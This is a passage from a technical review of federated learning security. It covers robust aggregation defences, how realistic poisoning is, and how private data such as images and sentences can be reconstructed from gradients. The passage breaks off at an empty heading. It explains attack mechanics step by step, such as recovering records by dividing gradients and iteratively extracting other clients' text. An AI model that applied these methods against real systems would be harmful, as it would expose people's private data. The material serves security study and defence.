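If v is 1.0 and τ is 0.2, the five updates in the opening example differ from v by 0, 0.1, −0.1, 0.2 and −21. Clipping changes the last difference to −0.2, so the differences add up to zero and the result is 1.0. The computation grows only with n × d. The proof holds when at most 10 per cent of participants are attackers, and its error bound contains a factor of 4,000, so the error is limited but not necessarily small. In experiments with 25 participants training on CIFAR-10, of whom 5 were attackers (11 for one of the attacks), momentum generally improved every rule, and centred clipping did best in almost every test.

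Momentum works better for hospitals than for phones, because a phone may take part only once and so have no history to average. If different participants can be malicious in each round, the impossibility result also applies to methods with memory. Momentum smooths out only random noise, so an honest clinic with unusual patients will still send updates that differ from the others in every round.

### When honest participants disagree

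Suppose eight participants send an update of 0 and two send 1. The median, Krum, and a trimmed mean that drops two values at each end all give 0. This is the right answer if the two are attackers, but if they are clinics with unusual patients, the model learns nothing from them.

Ordinary data can cause this without any attacker. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, trained a digit recogniser with 20 honest participants whose data differed, and made some digits much rarer than others. In another experiment the digits were equally common, but 5 of 25 participants were attackers who copied one honest participant's updates. The server cannot filter out these copies by their content, because they are identical to honest updates. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

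| Server's rule | Rare digits, no attackers | Equally common digits, a fifth of participants copying |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 37.3 |
| Median | 80.4 | 64.3 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 91.5 |

When the server used the median or Krum, the model in the first experiment learned mainly the two or three most common digits. When all participants had similar data, every rule in the table stayed above 90 per cent in both experiments. Plain averaging did best against the copying attack, although it is weak against model replacement.

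No better formula can remove the problem entirely if the server must tolerate any two attackers. In the example of eight 0s and two 1s, if the attackers sent the 1s, the honest updates are all 0 and the correct answer is 0. If they sent two of the 0s, the honest updates are six 0s and two 1s, and the correct answer is their average, 0.25. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them. If it outputs 0, its squared error in the second case is 0.0625, a third of the honest updates' variance of 0.1875.

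Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, prove the general version. For any rule that relies only on the updates, there are cases in which

squared error ≥ f/(n − 2f) × variance of the honest updates

For ten participants and two attackers, f/(n − 2f) is 2/6, or one third, as in the example. Bareilles and colleagues calculate how far particular rules are from this limit. According to their formulas, the worst-case factor for ten participants and two attackers is between 1 and 7.8 for Krum, and between 1.3 and 4.4 for MultiKrum when it averages eight updates. Because these ranges overlap, we can't tell from them which rule has the better worst case.

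The limit carries over to the finished model. Let G² be an upper bound on the average squared distance between the honest participants' gradients and their mean. Allouah and colleagues restate an earlier result that no training method can guarantee a squared gradient below a constant times

(f/n) × G²

Poisoned updates can cause an unavoidable error that grows with both the attackers' share of participants and how much participants' data differ. Longer training doesn't remove this error. However, the bucketing paper by Karimireddy and colleagues finds that training can still reach the best model if the data differ only mildly, or if the model is large enough to fit everyone's data at once.

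### Bucketing and mixing

Some methods come close to this limit by making the updates more alike before applying a robust rule. Bucketing randomly splits the participants into groups of s and averages each group's updates. Suppose five participants send 1 and four send −1. The true average is 0.11, but the median is 1. With three buckets of three, the median of the bucket averages is always 1/3 or −1/3, which is closer to the true average. But a single attacker can spoil a bucket, so the share of bad inputs can grow by a factor of s. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that bucketing brings Krum within a constant factor of the limit if fewer than a quarter of the participants are attackers. Their proof for the median allows just under half, but the error may grow with the number of parameters.

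These guarantees hold on average over the random shuffles, and an unlucky shuffle can do worse. *Fixing by Mixing* uses nearest-neighbour mixing, which involves no randomness. The server replaces each update with the average of its n − f nearest updates, including itself, and then applies the usual rule. In the example with eight 0s and two 1s, the 0s stay at 0 and each 1 becomes 0.25. The updates are now closer together, but the median is still 0, so the minority still has no effect on the result.

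Allouah and colleagues tested mixing on handwritten digits with 17 participants, 4 of them attackers, and extremely uneven data. Without attackers, plain averaging reached 98 per cent accuracy. The table shows each method's lowest accuracy across five attacks.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10% | 36% | 70% |
| Median | 19% | 43% | 75% |
| Trimmed mean | 27% | 43% | 79% |

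These accuracies are the highest reached at any point during training, so they somewhat overstate performance. The proof also doesn't explain the improvement. If a rule's worst-case factor is κ and f of the n participants are attackers, the proof guarantees a factor of at most 8f/(n − f) × (κ + 1) after mixing. With 4 attackers among 17 participants, this bound is about 2.5 × (κ + 1), which is higher than κ. With 1 attacker among 100, it is 0.08 × (κ + 1), a real improvement for Krum. The trimmed mean was already within a constant factor of the limit without mixing, yet its accuracy fell to 27 per cent. The error bound is proportional to heterogeneity, so it guarantees little when heterogeneity is extreme.

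### Defences with outside information

The limit applies to servers that have only the updates to work with. A server that also has a trustworthy reference can do better, and two recent defences use one.

In EnCAgg, the server has at least two participants it knows to be honest. It finds the two directions in which the updates vary most and plots each update as a point in that plane. It uses the distances between the known honest participants' points to set how close two updates must be to count as neighbours. It then clusters the points and picks out the cluster that contains the known honest participants or lies nearest to them. A small neural network adds artificial points around the edge of that cluster, which can connect outlying honest updates to it. After clustering again, the server discards the artificial points and averages the original updates of the participants in the honest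 cluster.

Zhang and colleagues tested EnCAgg on CIFAR-10 with 20 participants. The table shows the accuracy in per cent with no attackers and with 10 or 60 per cent of participants using the attack from *A Little Is Enough*. These shares of attackers are maximums because the attackers sometimes behaved honestly.

| Server's rule | No attackers | 10% attackers | 60% attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 82.0 | 37.1 | 16.8 |
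| Krum | 73.5 | 73.3 | 17.2 |
| Median | 62.1 | 31.9 | 16.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 81.2 | 36.2 | 16.7 |
| FLTrust | 80.6 | 56.5 | 20.2 |
| EnCAgg | 81.6 | 81.0 | 80.7 |

FLTrust held up much better against another attack, with 79.4 per cent accuracy when 60 per cent of participants were malicious. The share of malicious participants it can tolerate therefore depends on the attack.

The paper also tests an attack designed against EnCAgg, which hides the harmful change in directions that the two-dimensional plot leaves out. With 60 per cent attackers, EnCAgg's accuracy was still 94.7 per cent, compared with 69.7 to 76.1 per cent for the other methods. This is stronger evidence than a test with standard attacks, though a different attack might work better. The paper's convergence proof nominally covers any share of attackers, but it assumes that the honest updates outweigh any malicious ones that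 get past the filter. EnCAgg's main practical requirement is that the server knows some participants are honest. In the 60 per cent test, eight participants were honest, and under the paper's rules the server could know between two and four of them. A group of hospitals might be able to vouch for a few members, but a server dealing with anonymous phones would find this much harder.

Accuracy can also hide damage to particular groups. *GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies attackers who try to make a model both less accurate and less fair. The attackers change a sensitive attribute in their training data, for example by recording women as men, and also tamper with their updates. In one version every attacker does both, and in another they split the two tasks between them.

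The GuardFed defence gives each participant a trust score:

trust = similarity × e^(−τ × unfairness)

The server measures similarity as in FLTrust, but against a server model trained to treat the groups alike. To measure unfairness, the server runs the participant's model on its own data and compares how often the model predicts "yes" for each group, counting only people whose correct answer is "yes". The number τ, which is unrelated to the clipping limit, sets how heavily unfairness counts. The server averages only the updates whose trust exceeds a threshold. As reference data, the server needs 1 per cent of the original training data, and it generates synthetic records equal to another 4 per cent.

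One test used COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, with race as the sensitive attribute. In each round, 20 of 100 participants took part, and a fifth of those were attackers. When data were uneven and the attackers divided the work, the results were as follows:

| Server's rule | Accuracy | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 54.6% | Not meaningful at this accuracy |
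| Median | 65.3% | 25.8 points |
| FLTrust | 63.2% | 21.7 points |
| GuardFed | 65.8% | 5.5 points |

Median aggregation had almost the same accuracy as GuardFed but nearly five times the fairness gap. An operator who checked only accuracy would have missed this. Even without attackers, the median's gap was 19.4 points, so most of its unfairness came from the aggregation rule and the data rather than the attack.

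GuardFed was tested only on tables of personal data and attributes with two values, against attacks that were not designed with its trust score in mind. Training can also break down if τ is set too high, as it did on an income dataset under the divided attack when τ was 50. The server can protect only the groups it measures. A clinic whose patients are unusual in some other way could still get a low score because its update points away from the server's reference, as hospital A's did under FLTrust.

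## How well poisoning works under realistic conditions

The experiments described so far often gave the attacker control of a fifth or more of the participants. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so a fifth would be 200 million phones. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) use figures like these to argue that researchers have greatly exaggerated the danger to deployed systems. Later papers dispute their assumptions, especially about how many participants an attacker can control.

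### The case that phone systems are hard to poison

Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, estimate that an attacker could realistically tamper with the data on about 0.1 per cent of phones at most, or with the training software on 0.01 per cent. For Gboard, those shares would be a million phones and 100,000 phones. The estimates come from surveys and expert discussions, not from counts of phones that attackers have taken over. *BadSampler* (2024), a later poisoning attack, used the same ranges in its tests.

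The argument for such low limits is mainly about cost. An attacker who buys phones pays about $25 for each, or $2.5 million for 100,000 phones and $5 billion for 200 million. The attacker must then take control of each phone's operating system, evade Google's malware scans and keep the code working as the app and the training program change. Anyone able to do all this could make money more directly by stealing bank logins. An insider at the app's maker might reach 10 per cent of phones, but could probably take over the server as well.

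The paper reports tests of both kinds of poisoning against plain averaging, with 34,000 participants for handwritten characters, 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 5,000 for shopping records. The table gives the model's accuracy as a percentage.

| Dataset | No attack | False data from 0.1% of participants | Written updates from 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
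| Shopping records | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

These figures are less reliable than they look. For handwriting, another passage in the paper gives losses of about 5 points from false data (instead of 2) and 2 points from written updates (instead of 10). The last CIFAR-10 figure cannot describe a fixed group of attackers, because 0.01 per cent of 1,000 participants is a tenth of a participant.

A bigger problem is that the paper scores each model by its highest accuracy in any round. Against plain averaging, the attacker multiplies its update by an enormous number, such as 10^20, which ruins the model the first time the server picks a compromised participant. In the handwriting test, the server picked 50 participants in each of 500 rounds. With 0.01 per cent of participants compromised, the chance that it picked at least one of them is roughly 90 per cent. Most runs would then have ended with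 a useless model, and the reported accuracy would come from a round before the attack began.

The results for servers with a defence are more convincing. With clipping, trimmed mean or MultiKrum, attacks within the paper's limits reduced accuracy by at most one percentage point. Even with 1 per cent of participants compromised, the loss stayed below one point in most settings. A longer test ran for 5,000 rounds, with 0.1 per cent of participants sending updates written by the attacker. Accuracy was unaffected with trimmed mean and MultiKrum, and fell by less than 5 per cent with clipping, which needs the least computation of the three.

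An even simpler way to contain false data is to limit how many examples each participant may train on. The phone's training program can enforce this limit, because an attacker who only alters data does not change the program.

Shejwalkar and colleagues are inconsistent about how much damage matters. They justify studying untargeted attacks by arguing that a fall in accuracy from 85 per cent to between 78 and 82 would be commercially significant and hard to notice, since the operator wouldn't know that 85 was possible. Later they treat losses of 2 and 5 percentage points as minor. They also did not test backdoors. In the word-prediction experiment with model replacement, eight attackers among 80,000 participants (0.01 per cent) made the backdoor work half the time. The server in that experiment did not clip updates, but the result shows that keeping the share of attackers tiny is not a sufficient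 defence.

For hospitals and banks, the paper tested only false records supplied by patients or customers, and found that they had no effect. It dismisses model poisoning because an attacker would have to break into a professionally run organisation and stay there throughout training, or a member organisation would have to breach its contract. This argument is reasonable for outsiders, but a dishonest employee with access to the training software would not need to break in.

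### Compromised phones and fake ones

All these limits assume that the attacker cannot add fake participants. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that an operator facing millions of fake accounts should fix its identity checks before it deploys federated learning. Xie and colleagues consider fake participants the more realistic threat. In their CIFAR-10 tests with 1,200 real participants, adding 60 fake ones was enough for PoisonedFL to break clipping and every other defence except MultiKrum and FLAME.

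The two findings about clipping are compatible, because the damage clipping allows grows with the attackers' share. With a clipping limit of τ, attackers with a 0.01 per cent share can move the model by at most 0.1τ over 1,000 rounds, a tenth of the largest update allowed. Attackers with a 5 per cent share can move it by up to 50τ if they always push in the same direction. Clipping is therefore a good defence when something else keeps the attackers' share very small.

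Xie and colleagues also give the sceptics some support. Most older attacks need information about honest updates, which fake clients lack. When the fake clients had to use synthetic data, the attack by Fang and colleagues left the error on handwritten digits at 4.7 per cent under a median rule, the same as with no attack. With access to every honest update, it raised the error to only 8.4 per cent. PoisonedFL, which needs neither synthetic data nor honest updates, raised it to 86.5 per cent. Xie and colleagues accept that all these attacks are harder to carry out among verified institutions such as hospitals.

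*Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024), which shares an author with *Back to the Drawing Board*, proposes combining a few compromised real participants with many fake ones. The attacker trains an image generator on the real participants' data and gives the generated images to the fake participants, which can then compute realistic updates. The costs below assume that a hijacked device sells for $1 and that one in a hundred runs the target application. The system had about 1,000 participants, 10 per cent of them malicious, and trained on CIFAR-10 with clipping.

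| Attackers | Assumed cost | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 112 fake | $112 | 52.5% |
| 1 compromised, 110 fake | $111 | 49.5% |
| 3 compromised, 108 fake | $300 | 46.2% |
| 5 compromised, 106 fake | $500 | 44.8% |
| 100 compromised | $10,000 | 41.7% |

A similar model in the tests by Shejwalkar and colleagues reached 86.6 per cent accuracy without an attack, so even the cheapest option did severe damage. The prices are only assumptions, and the system is tiny. At the same prices, controlling 10 per cent of a system with 100 million real phones would cost about $1 billion with compromised phones or $11 million with fakes.

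Mozaffari and colleagues agree that Gboard and Apple's Siri can keep out large numbers of fakes. They see the danger in applications built on third-party federated learning software, and in devices such as cameras and routers that criminals already hijack in bulk. *XFED* (2026), by contrast, considers compromised devices more realistic than fakes, because silent malware has spread widely in practice. In its attack, each infected device prepares its own update without contacting the others. But malware that infects many phones doesn't necessarily reach the right app or get past its security checks, so its spread doesn't show what share of a federated system an attacker could control.

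### Backdoors under ideal and practical settings

*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes the backdoor tests that *Back to the Drawing Board* lacks. Chen, Zhao and colleagues built a testing framework called TFLlib and used it to simulate 100 participants, of whom between 1 and 10 per cent are malicious. The server picks 10 participants at random in each round and uses plain averaging.

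The ideal setting gives all participants similar data, equally capable devices and reliable connections. In the practical setting, their data differ, slower devices train less and some updates never arrive. The handwriting dataset is an exception because it keeps its natural division by writer in both settings.

Many papers report how often a backdoor works after the last round, which can be misleading if its success fluctuates. Chen and colleagues instead average over the last tenth of training, which is 200 rounds for images and 50 for text and tables. If R is the number of those rounds and a_t the backdoor's success rate after round t, they calculate:

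average success = (1/R) × sum of a_t

instability = √((1/R) × sum of (a_t − average success)²)

A backdoor whose success rate alternates between 90 and 10 per cent averages 50 per cent, with an instability of 40 points. Testing only after the last round would give either 90 or 10 per cent. The study measures ordinary accuracy in the same way, to see whether changes in it would reveal the attack.

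In the ideal setting, several attacks succeeded almost every time on many of the datasets. In the practical setting, the results depended much more on the data:

| Dataset | Results in the practical setting |
|---|---|
| Texas100 (hospital discharge records) | Edge-case backdoors stayed effective; distributed triggers, model replacement and Neurotoxin did much worse |
| Purchase100 (shopping records) | Distributed triggers did well at one share of attackers, but ordinary accuracy collapsed there; model replacement largely failed |
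| CIFAR-10 (small images) | Several attacks stayed strong, though some were unstable |
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | Some otherwise successful attacks were unstable |
| IMDB and AG News (film reviews and news articles) | Several attacks stayed strong, the best of them with little loss of ordinary accuracy |

Adding attackers did not always make a backdoor more successful. The edge-case result is the most worrying for hospitals because the attack persisted on medical records and an attacker can carry it out just by altering data.

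Chen and colleagues conclude that earlier tests substantially overestimate the risk. Their evidence supports this for some combinations of attack and data, but they tested no defence, so their results don't show which backdoors would survive clipping. TFLlib includes a range of untargeted attacks, but the paper omits their results as incomplete. It also leaves out details such as the triggers and scaling factors. Model replacement depends on scaling, which the paper's threat model rules out, so that attack's poor results are hard to interpret.

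"Practical" also means something different in TFLlib than it does for Shejwalkar and colleagues, who set a limit of 0.01 per cent of participants for model poisoning. The attacks in TFLlib use from 1 to 10 per cent of participants, which is 100 to 1,000 times that limit.

### How often the server picks an attacker

Chen and colleagues also argue from probability that many published attacks are unrealistic. Some attacks need several malicious participants in the same round. According to the paper, an attacker must compromise 71 of the 100 participants to have a 99 per cent chance of getting at least four of the ten places in a round. The correct number is 69, because the server picks ten different participants for each round; 71 would be right if it could pick the same participant twice.

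The correction hardly changes the argument, since 69 per cent is still implausibly high. With ten malicious participants, the chance of four or more being picked in a round is only 0.8 per cent, but many attacks need fewer than four. Model replacement needs one attacker in one round, and the server has a 67 per cent chance of picking at least one of the ten in each round.

The paper's second calculation is more misleading. It puts the chance of an attack lasting five rounds at 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000, and calls this almost impossible. But 0.1^5 is the chance that the server picks one given participant in all five given rounds. The chance that it picks at least one of ten malicious participants in each of those rounds is 0.67^5, or about 13 per cent. Over 500 rounds, the attacker is almost certain to get at least one such run of five.

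The same calculation gives different results for phones. The table compares TFLlib with a system of 100 million phones that picks 1,000 per round.

| System | Attackers per round, on average | Chance of at least one in a round | Chance of at least one in each of five given rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFLlib, 10% malicious | 1 | 67% | 13% |
| Phones, 0.1% malicious | 1 | 63% | 10% |
| Phones, 0.01% malicious | 0.1 | 10% | 0.0008% |

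The first two attackers take part in rounds about equally often, but the TFLlib attacker's update is combined with nine honest ones and the phone attacker's with 999. With clipping, the phone attacker would therefore have a hundredth of the TFLlib attacker's influence in a round. A small simulation can match either how often attackers take part in a large system or how much influence they have when they do, but not both.

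### Defences in available software and attacks on record

Chen and colleagues list 14 federated learning platforms, nine from industry and five from universities. Only three include a robust aggregation rule. IBM FL offers Krum, while Alibaba's FedScope and the academic project Flower offer both Krum and Bulyan. All 14 platforms offer at least one privacy technique.

The list somewhat understates protection against poisoning, because twelve of the platforms support differential privacy. Differential privacy usually involves clipping updates, the defence that did well when attackers were a small share of participants. But the list covers software features, and several of the packages only run simulations, so it doesn't show which defences operators have switched on.

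There appears to be no publicly documented case of an attacker poisoning a named, deployed federated system. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues give "real-world examples" such as tampering with models on connected devices and adding biased medical data, but these are types of attack rather than identified incidents. *Real-World Case Studies of Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications* (Sonawane, Shinde and colleagues) covers healthcare, finance and autonomous vehicles, but its case studies draw on academic research and industry reports as well as incidents.

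The lack of known cases is weak evidence that poisoning is difficult or unprofitable, because an operator might never notice a small loss of accuracy or a backdoor with a rare trigger.

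## How private data can be read from honest updates

A server can learn about the participants' data without breaking any rules, because each update depends on the data used to compute it. In the simplest case, the server can recover the data with one division. This works in a fully connected layer, a standard part of neural networks in which every neuron receives all the inputs.

### An exact leak in one layer

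A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and adds one more parameter, the bias. During training, the computer works out an error signal for the neuron, which shows how fast the model's error would grow if the neuron's output rose. The gradient for each weight is the error signal times the matching input, and the gradient for the bias is the error signal alone. This gives the formula that Zhao and colleagues describe as the basis of several attacks:

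input = weight gradient / bias gradient

Suppose a record has the values (0.2, 0.7) and the error signal is 0.5. The weight gradient is then (0.10, 0.35) and the bias gradient is 0.5. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives (0.2, 0.7), the exact record.

The model of recovery times is a single neuron. Suppose its weight is 10 and its bias is 20, and a clinic trains it on one patient, who had a severity score of 2 and took 44 days to recover. The model predicts 10 × 2 + 20 = 40 days. With the squared difference as the error, the error signal is 2 × (40 − 44) = −8, so the gradient is −16 for the weight and −8 for the bias. The server divides −16 by −8 to get the severity score, 2, and uses it to calculate the model's prediction of 40 days. An error signal of −8 means the prediction was 4 days too low, so the server concludes that the patient took 44 days.

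Batches make this harder because they mix records. Suppose the participant adds a second record, (0.6, 0.1), with an error signal of 0.25. It contributes a weight gradient of (0.15, 0.025), so the totals are (0.25, 0.375) for the weights and 0.75 for the bias. Dividing the weight totals by the bias total gives (0.33, 0.50), a weighted average of the two records that matches neither. The first record counts twice as much in this average because its error signal is twice as large.

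Batching does not always hide individual records. Many networks switch a neuron off when its weighted sum is negative, and a record that leaves a neuron off adds nothing to that neuron's gradient. If only one record in the batch switches a neuron on, dividing the neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient gives exactly that record. This is more likely to happen in a wide layer, and a malicious server can alter the model to make it happen more often. The layer must be the first in the network, because in later layers the ratio gives only intermediate values.

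Taking extra local steps does not hide the data of a participant that has only one record. With ordinary gradient descent, each step changes the bias by some number and the weights by that number times the record, so dividing the total weight change by the total bias change still gives the record.

### Searching for data that fit the gradient

When division doesn't work, the server can search for data that would have produced the gradient it received. Zhu, Liu and Han introduced this kind of gradient inversion in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019). The server starts with random noise in the shape of an image and calculates the gradient that this fake image would produce. It then adjusts the pixels to bring the fake gradient closer to the real one, and repeats this many times. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the general form in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*:

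minimise over x′ and y′: distance(gradient of (x′, y′), real gradient) + λ × penalty(x′)

Here x′ is the fake image, y′ is its label, and λ is the penalty's weight. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* used the ordinary distance between the two gradients and no penalty. Geiping and colleagues (2020) compared only the gradients' directions and added a penalty for large differences between neighbouring pixels, since natural images are mostly smooth.

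Another version narrows the search to images that a trained image generator can produce, but the generator can add details that were never in the original. In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) report reconstructed clocks that had the right outline but did not show the right time. A reconstructed medical scan could likewise look convincing without showing the patient's tumour.

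Large batches also give the server too many unknowns to solve for. Du and colleagues prove that if the data contain more numbers than the model has parameters, some other data would produce exactly the same gradient. The digit-recognition network, with 1,663,370 parameters, reaches this limit at 2,122 images of 784 pixels each. In practice, the search fails at much smaller batch sizes. Guo and colleagues derive a bound on the reconstruction error, with one term that grows with the square root of the batch size, so quadrupling the batch doubles that term. Their proof assumes that the search has a single lowest point, which is rarely true of neural networks.

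### Exact recovery of text

Text seems harder to recover than images because a word is either right or wrong. But this also lets the server test candidate words one at a time. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a vector of d numbers. Its first attention layer, which relates tokens to one another, multiplies these vectors by a matrix of weights. The gradient for that matrix is

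gradient = Zᵀ × E

Each row of Z is one token's vector, and the matching row of E holds that token's error signals. As in the fully connected layer, the gradient is a sum of inputs multiplied by error signals. Each column of the gradient is therefore a weighted sum of the token vectors, so it lies in their span, the set of all such sums.

Suppose d is 3 and the text has two tokens, with the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The third entry of every column in the gradient is then zero. No weighted sum of the columns can produce (0, 0, 1), so the server can rule out a token with that vector. A token with the vector (1, 1, 0) would pass this test even if it was not in the text, but such coincidences are rare when vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries.

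The 2024 attack DAGER tests the whole vocabulary in this way. It then builds sentences and checks them in the second layer, where a token's vector also depends on the tokens before it. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) restates DAGER's main theorem, that the gradient reveals the exact span if there are fewer than d tokens and E has full rank. Full rank means that no token's error signals are a combination of the others'. With d or more tokens, the span can fill the whole space, and then every candidate passes. For a small model with 768 numbers per vector (d = 768), 48 sentences of 16 tokens reach this limit.

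DAGER also fails if the server receives a slightly inaccurate gradient, because the true tokens no longer lie exactly in the span. TIGER replaces the pass-or-fail test with a distance that it can reduce gradually:

distance = ‖z − projection of z onto the span‖

The attack starts from a random but plausible vector z and adjusts it until its representations lie close to the spans in the first 15 layers. It does this from 500 starting points, keeps the best result and picks the token whose vector is most similar to it. For models that process text from left to right, it recovers one token at a time.

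Kalikman and colleagues tested both attacks on Gemma 3, a Google language model with four billion parameters, using sequences of 16 tokens. The scores, which range from 0 to 100, measure how many tokens the recovered and original texts share. The noise level is the standard deviation of the random noise added to each entry of the gradient.

| Sequences in the batch | Attack | No noise | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
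|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DAGER | 93.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | TIGER | 98.8 | 97.4 | 94.1 | 71.1 |
| 8 | DAGER | 85.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | TIGER | 92.2 | 83.9 | 27.8 | 19.4 |

In a separate test, noise barely affected the model's accuracy until it exceeded 0.01, ten times the highest level in the table. An operator could therefore add more noise than TIGER was tested against. Kalikman and colleagues did not test noise together with clipping, the combination that differential privacy usually requires. TIGER also assumes that the server knows the number and length of the sequences and receives the gradient of a single batch.

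### Learning facts without recovering records

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know only whether a participant trained on it. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a cancer dataset, where a person's presence suggests that they have cancer. The attacker can watch how the model's prediction for the record changes over the training rounds, since models usually do better on records they have trained on.

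A participant can make the difference clearer by sending updates that make the model worse on that record. If another participant holds the record, its training quickly repairs the damage. *Find a Scapegoat* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with wrong labels. The attacker mixes in correctly labelled examples until the angle between its update and any honest update is no larger than the largest angle between two honest updates. This disguises the update in much the same way as the Min-Max poisoning attack, but the aim is to breach privacy.

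In property inference, the attacker looks for a general feature of a participant's data, such as the age or sex of its patients. The attacker calculates gradients on sample data with and without the feature and checks which ones the participant's update resembles.

Label inference finds the data's categories, and it can be very easy. Suppose a classifier gives a patient's three possible diagnoses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the second is correct. With the usual error measure, the bias gradients in the last layer are these probabilities with 1 subtracted from the correct one, or (0.5, −0.7, 0.2). The only negative number marks the patient's diagnosis. According to Du and colleagues, newer attacks can also estimate how many examples of each label a batch contains.

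### Why reconstruction often fails

Du and colleagues argue that gradient inversion is a limited threat in practice, because most successful demonstrations give the server a raw gradient from one step on a small batch. They tested the attacks with participants taking more local steps. The table shows how much the reconstructed images differ from the originals on a perceptual scale. A score of 0 means identical, and Du and colleagues consider images above 0.1 unrecognisable.

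| Local steps | CIFAR-10, 4 images, pixel search | CIFAR-10, 4 images, generator | CIFAR-100, 8 images, pixel search | CIFAR-100, 8 images, generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.005 | 0.029 |
| 2 | 0.123 | 0.095 | 0.040 | 0.063 |
| 4 | 0.150 | 0.155 | 0.117 | 0.121 |
| 8 | 0.252 | 0.198 | 0.227 | 0.185 |

When participants split their images into batches, both attacks on CIFAR-10 passed 0.1 by the fourth batch, even if the server knew the batch size. The earlier FedAvg example used 240 local steps, far more than any of these tests.

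The attacks' success also depends on the size of the data and the stage of training. They worked well on images smaller than 64 by 64 pixels in batches of fewer than 30, but poorly beyond those sizes. Du and colleagues also attacked nine networks throughout 100 rounds of training. Reconstructions from one of them, VGG-11, were useless after about 15 rounds. Guo and colleagues suggest that this happens because different records produce more similar gradients once a model is well trained.

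Simple processing of the update can also stop the attacks. Two-bit quantisation rounds each number to one of four values. If these are −0.5, −0.17, 0.17 and 0.5, the weight gradient (0.10, 0.35) becomes (0.17, 0.5), while the bias gradient stays at 0.5. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient now gives about (0.33, 1.0) instead of (0.2, 0.7). In one test by Du and colleagues, two-bit quantisation blocked the attacks and reduced accuracy by at most 5 per cent. Clipping had almost no effect on the attacks because it shrinks both gradients by the same factor, which leaves their ratio unchanged.

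Such defences may not preserve accuracy as well as claimed, because Du and colleagues treat accuracy losses of up to 30 per cent as acceptable. Sending only part of the gradient isn't necessarily safe. For GoogLeNet, a block with 2.27 per cent of the parameters gave a better reconstruction than the full gradient did (0.088 compared with 0.205, where lower is better), apparently because the block's gradient was easier to match.

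Guo and colleagues likewise find that updates are harder to invert when participants take several local steps. When participants fine-tuned with methods such as LoRA, attackers could reconstruct small images but not large ones. Du and colleagues tested only images, so their results do not show that text is equally safe.

### A participant that recovers other people's sentences

In *Stealing Exact Training Data From Other Clients During Federated Learning*, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) show that even an average of several participants' gradients can reveal text. Their attacker is an ordinary participant that follows the protocol. It subtracts one shared model from the next and divides by the learning rate to get the average gradient. With c participants of equal weight, it then removes its own contribution:

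others' average = (c × overall average − own gradient) / (c − 1)

The attack identifies the tokens in the text from the non-zero entries in the gradient for the token vectors. It assembles these tokens into candidate sentences, preferring those that fit the gradient and read like natural language. It then calculates the gradient each candidate would have produced and checks whether the averaged gradient contains it. If a candidate was in the text, the gradients for several of its tokens should all be present at about the same strength.

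Once the attacker has confirmed some sentences, it subtracts their gradients:

remainder = others' average − sum of (strength × gradient of each recovered sentence)

Removing these sentences makes the others easier to detect, so the attacker repeats the search until it finds nothing new. In one test, four other participants each trained on 32 sentences from film reviews. The first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences exactly, and seven more passes recovered another 49. Every sentence the attack accepted was correct. With e-mails from the energy company Enron, the attack recovered 123 of 128 excerpts, and the paper's examples include names, phone numbers and a home address.

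Shrikanth and colleagues' attack also works beyond DAGER's limit. With about four times as many tokens as there are numbers in a token vector, it recovered up to 80.2 per cent of the sentences exactly. DAGER recovered none, but it cannot recover the last token of a sentence in this setting, so even an otherwise perfect sentence scores zero. Shrikanth and colleagues' attack became less reliable with longer texts. On e-mails of up to 96 tokens, only two thirds of the sentences it accepted were correct.

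The main condition is that every participant sends a raw gradient from one step, calculated on the same shared model. In FedAvg, later local steps start from parameters that the attacker never sees, so a recovered sentence's gradient on the shared model may not match what the participant sent. Shrikanth and colleagues nevertheless report the same recovery in 20 FedAvg settings with different numbers of local steps. The learning rates may have been low enough that the model barely changed between steps, so this result doesn't show that the attack works after substantial local training.

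The attack depends on several other conditions:

| Condition | Result without it |
|---|---|
| Participants add no noise | No sentences recovered at any noise level tested |
| The server uses a plain or weighted average | No sentences recovered with FedAdam, which rescales each parameter separately |
| The model runs its attention and feed-forward parts side by side, as Pythia and GPT-J do | 38 of 2,208 sentences recovered from GPT-2, using a reduced version of the attack |
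| The average covers a limited amount of text | Recovery approached zero in the largest tests |

The participants must also train the full model, because the attack needs the gradients for the token vectors, and participants using LoRA would not normally send them. These conditions rule out most phone systems, where hundreds or thousands of devices contribute to each average. A few law firms or hospitals that fine-tune a suitable model on short texts could meet the conditions, but only if they accept the many extra rounds that FedSGD requires.

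### Poisoning the model to learn more

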